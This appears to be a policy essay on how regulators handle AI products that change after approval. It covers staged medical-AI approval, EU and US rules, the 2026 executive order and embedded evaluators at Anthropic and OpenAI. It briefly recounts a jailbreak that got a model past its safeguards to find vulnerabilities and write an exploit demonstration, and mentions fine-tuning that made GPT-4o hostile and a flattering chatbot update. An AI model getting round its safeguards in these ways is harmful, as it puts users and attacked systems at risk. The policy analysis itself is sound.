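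The hospitals have a stronger case. A small hospital might see too few patients to detect a rare fault, and it cannot inspect the model. A maker can combine results from all its customers. But the hospital knows what happened to the patient, and the maker often does not. If the device runs on another company's model, that company may be the only one that knows when the model changed. A duty on the maker alone would therefore work only if the hospital shared patient outcomes and the model developer shared the dates of changes.

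Kellie Owens, who studies medical ethics at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should ensure their products keep working well, but said "that's not always happening". Meeting patients' requests would also require new kinds of data. A program that sends healthy people for unnecessary tests might never appear in injury reports, though it could worry many people and waste their time.

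### L-plates and other kinds of staged approval

Staged approval lets a regulator accept uncertainty at the start while limiting how many people it affects. The FDA's paper describes an early stage called shadow deployment, in which a device processes real cases but its outputs do not affect anyone's care. Researchers can compare its decisions with the doctors', but they cannot tell from this whether a doctor would have followed the device's wrong answers.

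The agency is also running a pilot called TEMPO, which lets some companies collect real-world data without first getting the usual authorisation, according to MedTech Dive. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

In September 2026 the UK's National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare proposed an "L-plate" for medical AI, which would allow supervised use in real care before a product has earned full permission. The name comes from the red L displayed by learner drivers in Britain, who may drive on public roads only with an experienced driver beside them. The MHRA, the UK's medical regulator, set up the commission in 2025. The MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, wants to put more weight on surveillance after sale.

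The comparison with learner drivers doesn't hold when the product changes. A driver is still the same person the day after passing the test, but a medical AI product could get a new model a month after earning its licence, and the evidence from the supervised period would be about the old model. A regulator using L-plates needs a rule for when a changed product must return to supervised use.

Utah already has a scheme with exact thresholds. On 5 October 2026 a state-approved pilot began in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health can issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Physician review loosens as the number of patients grows, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026):

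| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

The rule of three implies that if 100 prescriptions included no unsafe ones, the true rate of unsafe prescriptions would probably be below 3%. After 500, the limit would be 0.6%. Even 0.6% would be too high for a dangerous drug, but with the restricted list, a bad choice should usually do limited harm. The list also keeps working when the model changes, provided it is enforced by ordinary software rather than by an instruction to the model.

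Physicians can judge a prescription on the day the AI system writes it, without waiting for a patient to have a reaction. But they can catch only mistakes they would recognise, so their review will not reveal a mistaken belief about a treatment that they share with the system.

### Whether the count should restart

Suppose the company changes the underlying model after 600 patients. If the patient count does not restart, physicians check only a weekly sample of the new version's decisions from its first day. With a 10% sample, the new version would make an average of ten unsafe decisions before reviewers saw one. The first 600 patients would give some reassurance about the product's prompts, drug list and procedures, but much less about the new model's judgement.

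If the count restarts, every version gets the same scrutiny, but a product with few patients might never get past the early stages. The table shows what would happen if each version lasted 43 days, the median for OpenAI's chat model:

| Patients a day | Days to reach 100 | Days to reach 500 | Share of the version lifetime after patient 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | None |
| 20 | 5 | 25 | 42% |
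| 100 | 1 | 5 | 88% |

A small company could avoid repeated restarts by changing its model less often, and a dated snapshot would usually let it wait a year. At five patients a day, it would then spend 100 days of the year in the first two stages. Having to restart gives the company a reason to make only worthwhile changes, but it could also lead the company to delay fixing a security problem or a known fault. A full restart after every change could therefore sometimes reduce safety.

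Exempting small changes from review would let some risky ones through, because the size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. One line in a system prompt made Claude Code worse in April 2026. A regulator could instead look at how much the system's decisions change. Before release, the company could run the new version on the 500 cases that physicians have already reviewed. If the new version chose a different treatment in 15 of them, physicians would need to read only those 15. If none of the new choices was unsafe, the company would have roughly the same statistical assurance as from 500 new patients of the same kind.

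This shortcut may not work if the system asks patients questions, because the new version might ask about something the old one never raised, and the stored record would contain no answer. The company could also end up tuning its product to the same 500 cases, so it would need to add new ones regularly.

A sensible rule would therefore restart the first count but not necessarily the second. After any change that could affect what the product prescribes, a physician would approve the next 100 prescriptions before patients received them. If those were safe and the stored cases showed no problem, the product could return to its previous stage. At five patients a day, this would take 20 days instead of 100. Urgent corrections could go out at once under the same supervision.

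If a company restored an earlier version after a fault, it could keep the count that version had already reached, provided it restored the same model, prompt, tools and settings. It would then have no reason to leave a bad update in use just to avoid restarting the count.

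## How rules for general-purpose AI handle updates

The company with the chest X-ray program can write a change plan because it knows what the program is for and how to test it. A general-purpose model has no single task, and the largest developers release a new model about every two months. A regulator has to either decide which changes between releases count as a new product or supervise the company that makes the changes.

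### What an approval would cover

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as the power to make a company test its product, combined with the power to refuse permission based on the results. They argue that this works for drugs because several conditions hold, starting with an identifiable thing to regulate. The law defines what a new drug is, and regulation applies to the molecule even more than to the firm that makes it.

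AI systems do not fit this condition well. A developer can alter a model's risk by fine-tuning it, and a business can do so by putting it in a new scaffold. Conversely, a newly trained model might be so similar to an existing one that a regulator need not treat it as new.

The unit also matters for collecting evidence. Thousands of patients with the same hip implant have comparable experiences, so a regulator can pool them. When a regulator learns of a fault in one AI system, it has to work out which other systems share it, and this gets harder as people modify them in different ways.

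It is also unclear when a developer should need approval. A drug that fails in development rarely hurts anyone, but someone could steal an unreleased model and use it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a developer should need permission for a large training run as well as for release. The Medicare breach, which happened during OpenAI's internal training and evaluation, is another reason to consider requiring permission before release.

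They consider the difficulty of enforcing the rules and the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk greater obstacles than defining the product. They do not think approval is impossible. The US drug law of 1906 let the government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but not refuse them beforehand. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962.

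### A certificate without an expiry date

*Certified Safe* (2024) is a detailed proposal for approving AI models, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies types of aircraft. It would work in four steps:

1. A developer that plans a training run above a set amount of computing applies to a new regulator for permission to train.
2. During training, the developer and the regulator agree on a list of safety requirements and a test for each one.
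3. The developer runs the tests on the finished model, and the regulator repeats a sample of them.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a certificate that sets out where and how the developer may deploy it, with instructions for keeping it safe.

The rules for changing a model are looser after certification. If the developer fine-tunes the model during step 3 to make it pass, it has to repeat a large, representative sample of the tests already done. Once issued, the certificate needs no regular renewal, and the developer only has to notify the regulator when it plans to fine-tune the model to fix a safety or security problem. The model stays in use, and a sample of the tests is rerun for significant changes.

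This arrangement lets a developer repair a fault quickly, but a sample can miss new damage. Suppose the certificate rests on 50 tests and the regulator chooses 10 at random to rerun. If the update has spoiled the result of one test, the chance of missing it is 80%. If it has spoiled three, the chance of missing all of them is

(40 × 39 × 38) ÷ (50 × 49 × 48) = 0.50

or about 50%. Rerunning every automated test would often be cheap, as the proposal itself points out, because most of the cost lies in building a test. Tests that need human experts would still be expensive to repeat.

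The regulator and the developer would also retest models that had not changed, because new scaffolds and other techniques can make an old model more capable. Deploying a model outside the certificate's conditions would be illegal, which adds some protection. A developer allowed to offer a model for conversation might have to seek permission again before connecting it to bank accounts.

All this assumes that the regulator knows which version the public is using. *Certified Safe* ranks unauthorised deployment, including swapping one model for another, among the problems that most need further work. It cites the example of Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. A hash can prove that two weight files are identical, but an inspector would still have to find out which file the developer's servers were running, and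 with what prompt and tools.

### What triggers a new assessment

Current laws on general-purpose models are much lighter than drug-style approval. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union's AI Act goes further, with binding duties to assess and reduce the risks of the most powerful models, but it doesn't require a regulator's approval before release either.

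The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main pre-training run. It remains the same model however the original developer later changes it, and the developer's duties last for its whole life. Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

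Few fine-tuning jobs come near that limit. The computing needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens it processes, so if the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, another company would need about 5 trillion to reach the limit. The 6,000 flawed programming examples that made GPT-4o hostile would come to about 3 million tokens at 500 tokens each, or one five-millionth of the original training. A computing threshold therefore cannot show which changes make a model dangerous, though it does identify the companies that can afford to run safety tests.

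The EU's code of practice, also from July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter covers models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer gives the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable, and must update the report if it has reason to think that this justification has been "materially undermined". The code's examples of what could undermine it include further training, new tools and extra computing when the model answers. If the developer's own change is the reason for the update, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Even without such a reason, the developer must generally update reports on its most capable models every six months.

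California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires a developer to publish a report on risks and intended uses when it releases a new model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must explain in their own published frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial, as the law sets no numerical test. This lets them adapt the test as the technology changes, but it also leaves the decision to developers that may prefer not to publish a report. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's approach closely, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

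Companies also set their own triggers for reassessing models. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment when a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The second condition partly addressed bio-creep, because many small updates would eventually trigger a new assessment. Anthropic's February 2026 policy relies more on risk reports that cover its models together and are published every three to six months. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework applies to new frontier models, to updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability, and to changes in deployment that make earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable".

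| Rules | Trigger | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The case for acceptable risk has been "materially undermined" | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California, SB 53 | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
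| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | 72 hours |
| Anthropic, policy of February 2026 | A regular risk report, or a model much more capable than those in the last one | The legal deadlines apply |
| OpenAI, framework of April 2025 | Earlier reports are "no longer reasonably applicable" | The legal deadlines apply |

### A retraining, a prompt and a tool

Suppose a developer makes three changes to a chatbot in one month. It retrains the model on a large amount of new data, rewrites the system prompt to make the chatbot friendlier, and adds a tool that lets it send emails. The rules would probably treat them as follows:

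| Rules | Large retraining | New system prompt | New email tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | New assessment before release if capabilities change materially | Only if it materially changes the risk | New assessment before release if the change is material |
| California and New York | New report very likely | Probably nothing, since the model is the same | Unclear; depends on the developer's own criteria |
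| Anthropic | Published analysis if the model is much more capable | Usually left to the next regular report | Usually left to the next regular report |
| OpenAI | New assessment if it produces a new frontier model or a large gain in capability | Only if earlier reports no longer apply | New assessment if the feature is significant enough |

The retraining triggers all the rules, but the prompt change doesn't automatically trigger any. This is partly because California's law regulates models, and a system prompt is part of the system around the model. The rules also focus on catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, which a friendlier tone is unlikely to affect. Even the edited instructions that made Grok bring up "white genocide" would probably not have required a new report in California.

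The EU code handles the email tool best because its test is how a change affects risk, and it lists tools as an example. But the developer has to recognise a material change before it has done the full assessment. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to GPT-4o to have only a subtle effect, so it could have skipped a new assessment in good faith under a rule based on expected effects.

Incident reports are supposed to catch what the triggers miss, but California's definition of a critical incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. A chatbot that flattered users for a weekend would not qualify. The deadlines also start only when the developer learns of the incident, so shortening them helps little when discovery takes most of the time. If OpenAI and Anthropic had taken 15 days to report the Medicare breach and the false police tip after finding them, the total times would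 have been up to 69 days and 87 days. The police case actually took 81 days.

### The US executive order of June 2026

The federal government has concentrated on the period before release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, requires officials to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together.

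A covered model could therefore go first to the government, then to a few partners and finally to the public. This resembles staged approval, except that the order doesn't specify how much evidence a model needs before it moves on. It also has no provision for updates to a model already on the market.

Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reported that a draft from late May had allowed 90 days. That is longer than any gap between successive flagship GPT or Claude Opus models in the year to November 2026, while thirty days is about half the usual gap. If the government had used all 90 days, each model would still have been under review when its successor was ready. Developers could have kept the same pace by having several models under review at once, but the public would always have been at least one model behind.

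The order does not authorise a mandatory licence or any requirement for permission before release. It does not ban such requirements either, since another clause preserves the powers that government departments already have under other laws. Taking part is voluntary, but companies that refuse might find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners, according to a law firm's briefing, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

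Officials showed companies the resulting framework on 4 August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the review, developers would store the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and keep detailed logs. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which is sensible because any change after the review makes the model people use less like the one the government tested.

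The framework excludes models whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can recall downloaded copies, so a check before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. Excluding open models makes more sense if the aim is to watch only the most capable models, most of which are closed. The framework was still unpublished in October, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it.

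### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable

The government's other powers became important ten days after the order. On 9 June Anthropic had released two products built on the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
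|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from both; Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves renewed access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The government used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known US use of such powers for this purpose. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both products down completely.

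The cause was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used one to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. The government gave no written details when it acted on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company objected that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known flaws. It argued that if such findings justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, because nobody knows how to make one completely resistant to jailbreaks.

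Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This comparison is useful because it measures what the jailbreak added to the tools attackers already had. But Anthropic ran the tests itself while trying to get its product back on sale, and the government has not published its own analysis.

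### What the government reassessed

Anthropic made the repair by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. In its account of the repair, the company does not mention retraining the underlying model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, examined both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong.

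The reassessment reasonably focused on the safeguards, since the complaint was about getting past them. The case also shows why a model is a poor unit for regulation. Fable and Mythos had the same weights but different risks, because Fable relied on classifiers and Mythos on a short list of users. A rule based only on the weights would have treated the two as one product, and Fable before and after the repair as the same product. A new classifier probably does not make a model "substantially modified" under California's law.

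The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If one attempt in 100 got through and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and repeated attempts would be easier to notice. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, not to others that people might find.

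The new classifier wrongly blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, though Anthropic has not said how many more. Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so some users now get part of their work from a different model. A review that tested only whether the jailbreak still worked would miss these side effects, whereas a drug regulator would want to know how a new ingredient affected the rest of the treatment.

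Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. That is long enough to study an attack, but if the company then deletes the records, nobody can use them to trace a harm that takes a year to appear.

### Criticism of the process

*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce. The episode also affected OpenAI. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, and had permission for a wider release by 8 July.

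The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the result a licensing system in disguise. It argues that nobody outside the government knows what made Fable too dangerous to sell or safe enough to return. It opposes FDA-style approval but concedes that the FDA has an established procedure, must give technical reasons, and answers to Congress. In its view, the informal system is harder to challenge than a formal one and makes it easier for officials to punish companies they dislike.

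The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also sees a licensing system but accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic has likewise said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and transparent law. The government may have good reasons to keep the details of a cyberattack secret, but it could still publish the standard it applies.

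A standard for scoring jailbreaks would help most after release, when a new one could appear any week. Anthropic is drafting such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily people could discover it. Anthropic would presumably give the Amazon finding a low score on the first two measures. The companies designing the scores would also have to respond to them, so a regulator would need to check the scores independently.

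Anthropic has also promised to share new safeguards with the government so officials can test them. This is closer to a rule for updates than anything in the executive order, but it is one company's promise and covers only changes made in response to significant jailbreaks or misuse.

### The FDA's attempt to approve companies

All the rules so far are triggered by a change to a product. Regulators could instead supervise the company, so that oversight continues however often the product changes. The FDA tried this for medical software in its Pre-Cert pilot, which ran from 2017 to 2022.

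The idea was to assess a company's culture and methods first. A company with a good record on matters such as patient safety, product quality and cybersecurity could release lower-risk software with a shorter review or none, and would then send the FDA data on how the software performed. Nine companies took part, including Apple, Roche and Verily, Google's sister company for health technology.

The pilot ended mainly because US law makes the FDA judge each device, and the agency could not excuse a trusted company from the requirements that applied to everyone else. During the pilot, the FDA had to put products through an existing route for new types of device, and few products were suitable. It therefore had little evidence on whether a good assessment of a company predicted safe software. In September 2022 the FDA concluded that the approach would need new legislation. The law Congress passed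 that December instead authorised change plans for individual devices.

The failure was more legal than practical, and the central assumption is still untested. A well-run company can still release a bad update, as Anthropic did with Claude Code in March 2026.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers instead of particular models or uses. Coverage could depend on how much a company spends on AI research. The company would then stay covered when it changed a prompt or a tool, and nobody would have to decide whether the result was a new model.

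Such a law could also cover what happens before and between releases, such as how a company protects its model weights and uses unreleased models internally. The approach also suits drug-style incentives. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable firm has good reason to stay in good standing with the regulator that will review its next one. An AI developer that releases a model every two months would have that reason throughout the year.

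A draft bill in the US House of Representatives took up part of this idea in June 2026. It would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. At the median lifetime of 43 days, OpenAI's chat model would go through about four versions between audits. The auditors could check how the company had tested all four, but too late to prevent their release.

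### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators can now monitor two AI companies more continuously. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope.

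These agreements help mainly by letting evaluators look at changes that never lead to a public report. Even before the agreements, Anthropic's staff, while gathering material for METR, found a security incident that an earlier search had missed.

Evaluators could also check a developer's habits without testing every version. Suppose a company makes hundreds of changes a year and skips its own required tests for 10% of them. An evaluator who examines 30 changes at random has a

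1 − 0.9³⁰ = 0.96

or 96% chance of finding at least one violation. The sample does not have to grow with the number of versions, so this kind of oversight can keep up with frequent updates. But it works only if the evaluator sees a complete list of changes, and it reveals whether the company ran the tests, not whether the tests were any good.

The evaluators may not be able to publish everything they find. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Some secrecy is justified, since describing an unfixed weakness would help attackers. But a six-week delay could mean users learn about a fault only after OpenAI has replaced the version that had it.

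Capture is a more gradual danger. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff may come to share the staff's view of which risks matter, and they depend on the company for access. Aviation shows that a regulator with legal powers can have this problem too. According to *Certified Safe*, Boeing persuaded the FAA in 2014 to exempt the 737 MAX from a safety requirement, and the company concealed what it knew about unsafe systems during certification. METR has no legal powers over Anthropic and works there under an agreement with the company.

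The comparison with bank examiners also exaggerates the scale, because there are far fewer large AI developers than US banks. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022, and regulators receive hundreds or thousands of figures on each large bank every quarter, as Carpenter and Ezell note. Even so, six people cannot follow every change at a company that released 12 models in nine months.

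Legal powers do not guarantee that companies keep their promises after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 further studies. Five years later, the makers had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. An AI developer that promised to study the long-term effects of a chatbot could fall behind in the same way, and after five years the version it had promised to study would have been out of use for years.

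Supervising a company also doesn't assess any one version of its model. A hospital that wants to know whether this month's model still gives safe advice about insulin learns little from a report that the developer's procedures are sound. Such a report is also of little use to a bank that has written its own system prompt and connected the model to its customers' accounts. The developer's evaluators may never see the bank's system, and the bank probably develops too little AI for a law like Ball and Ramakrishnan's to cover it.
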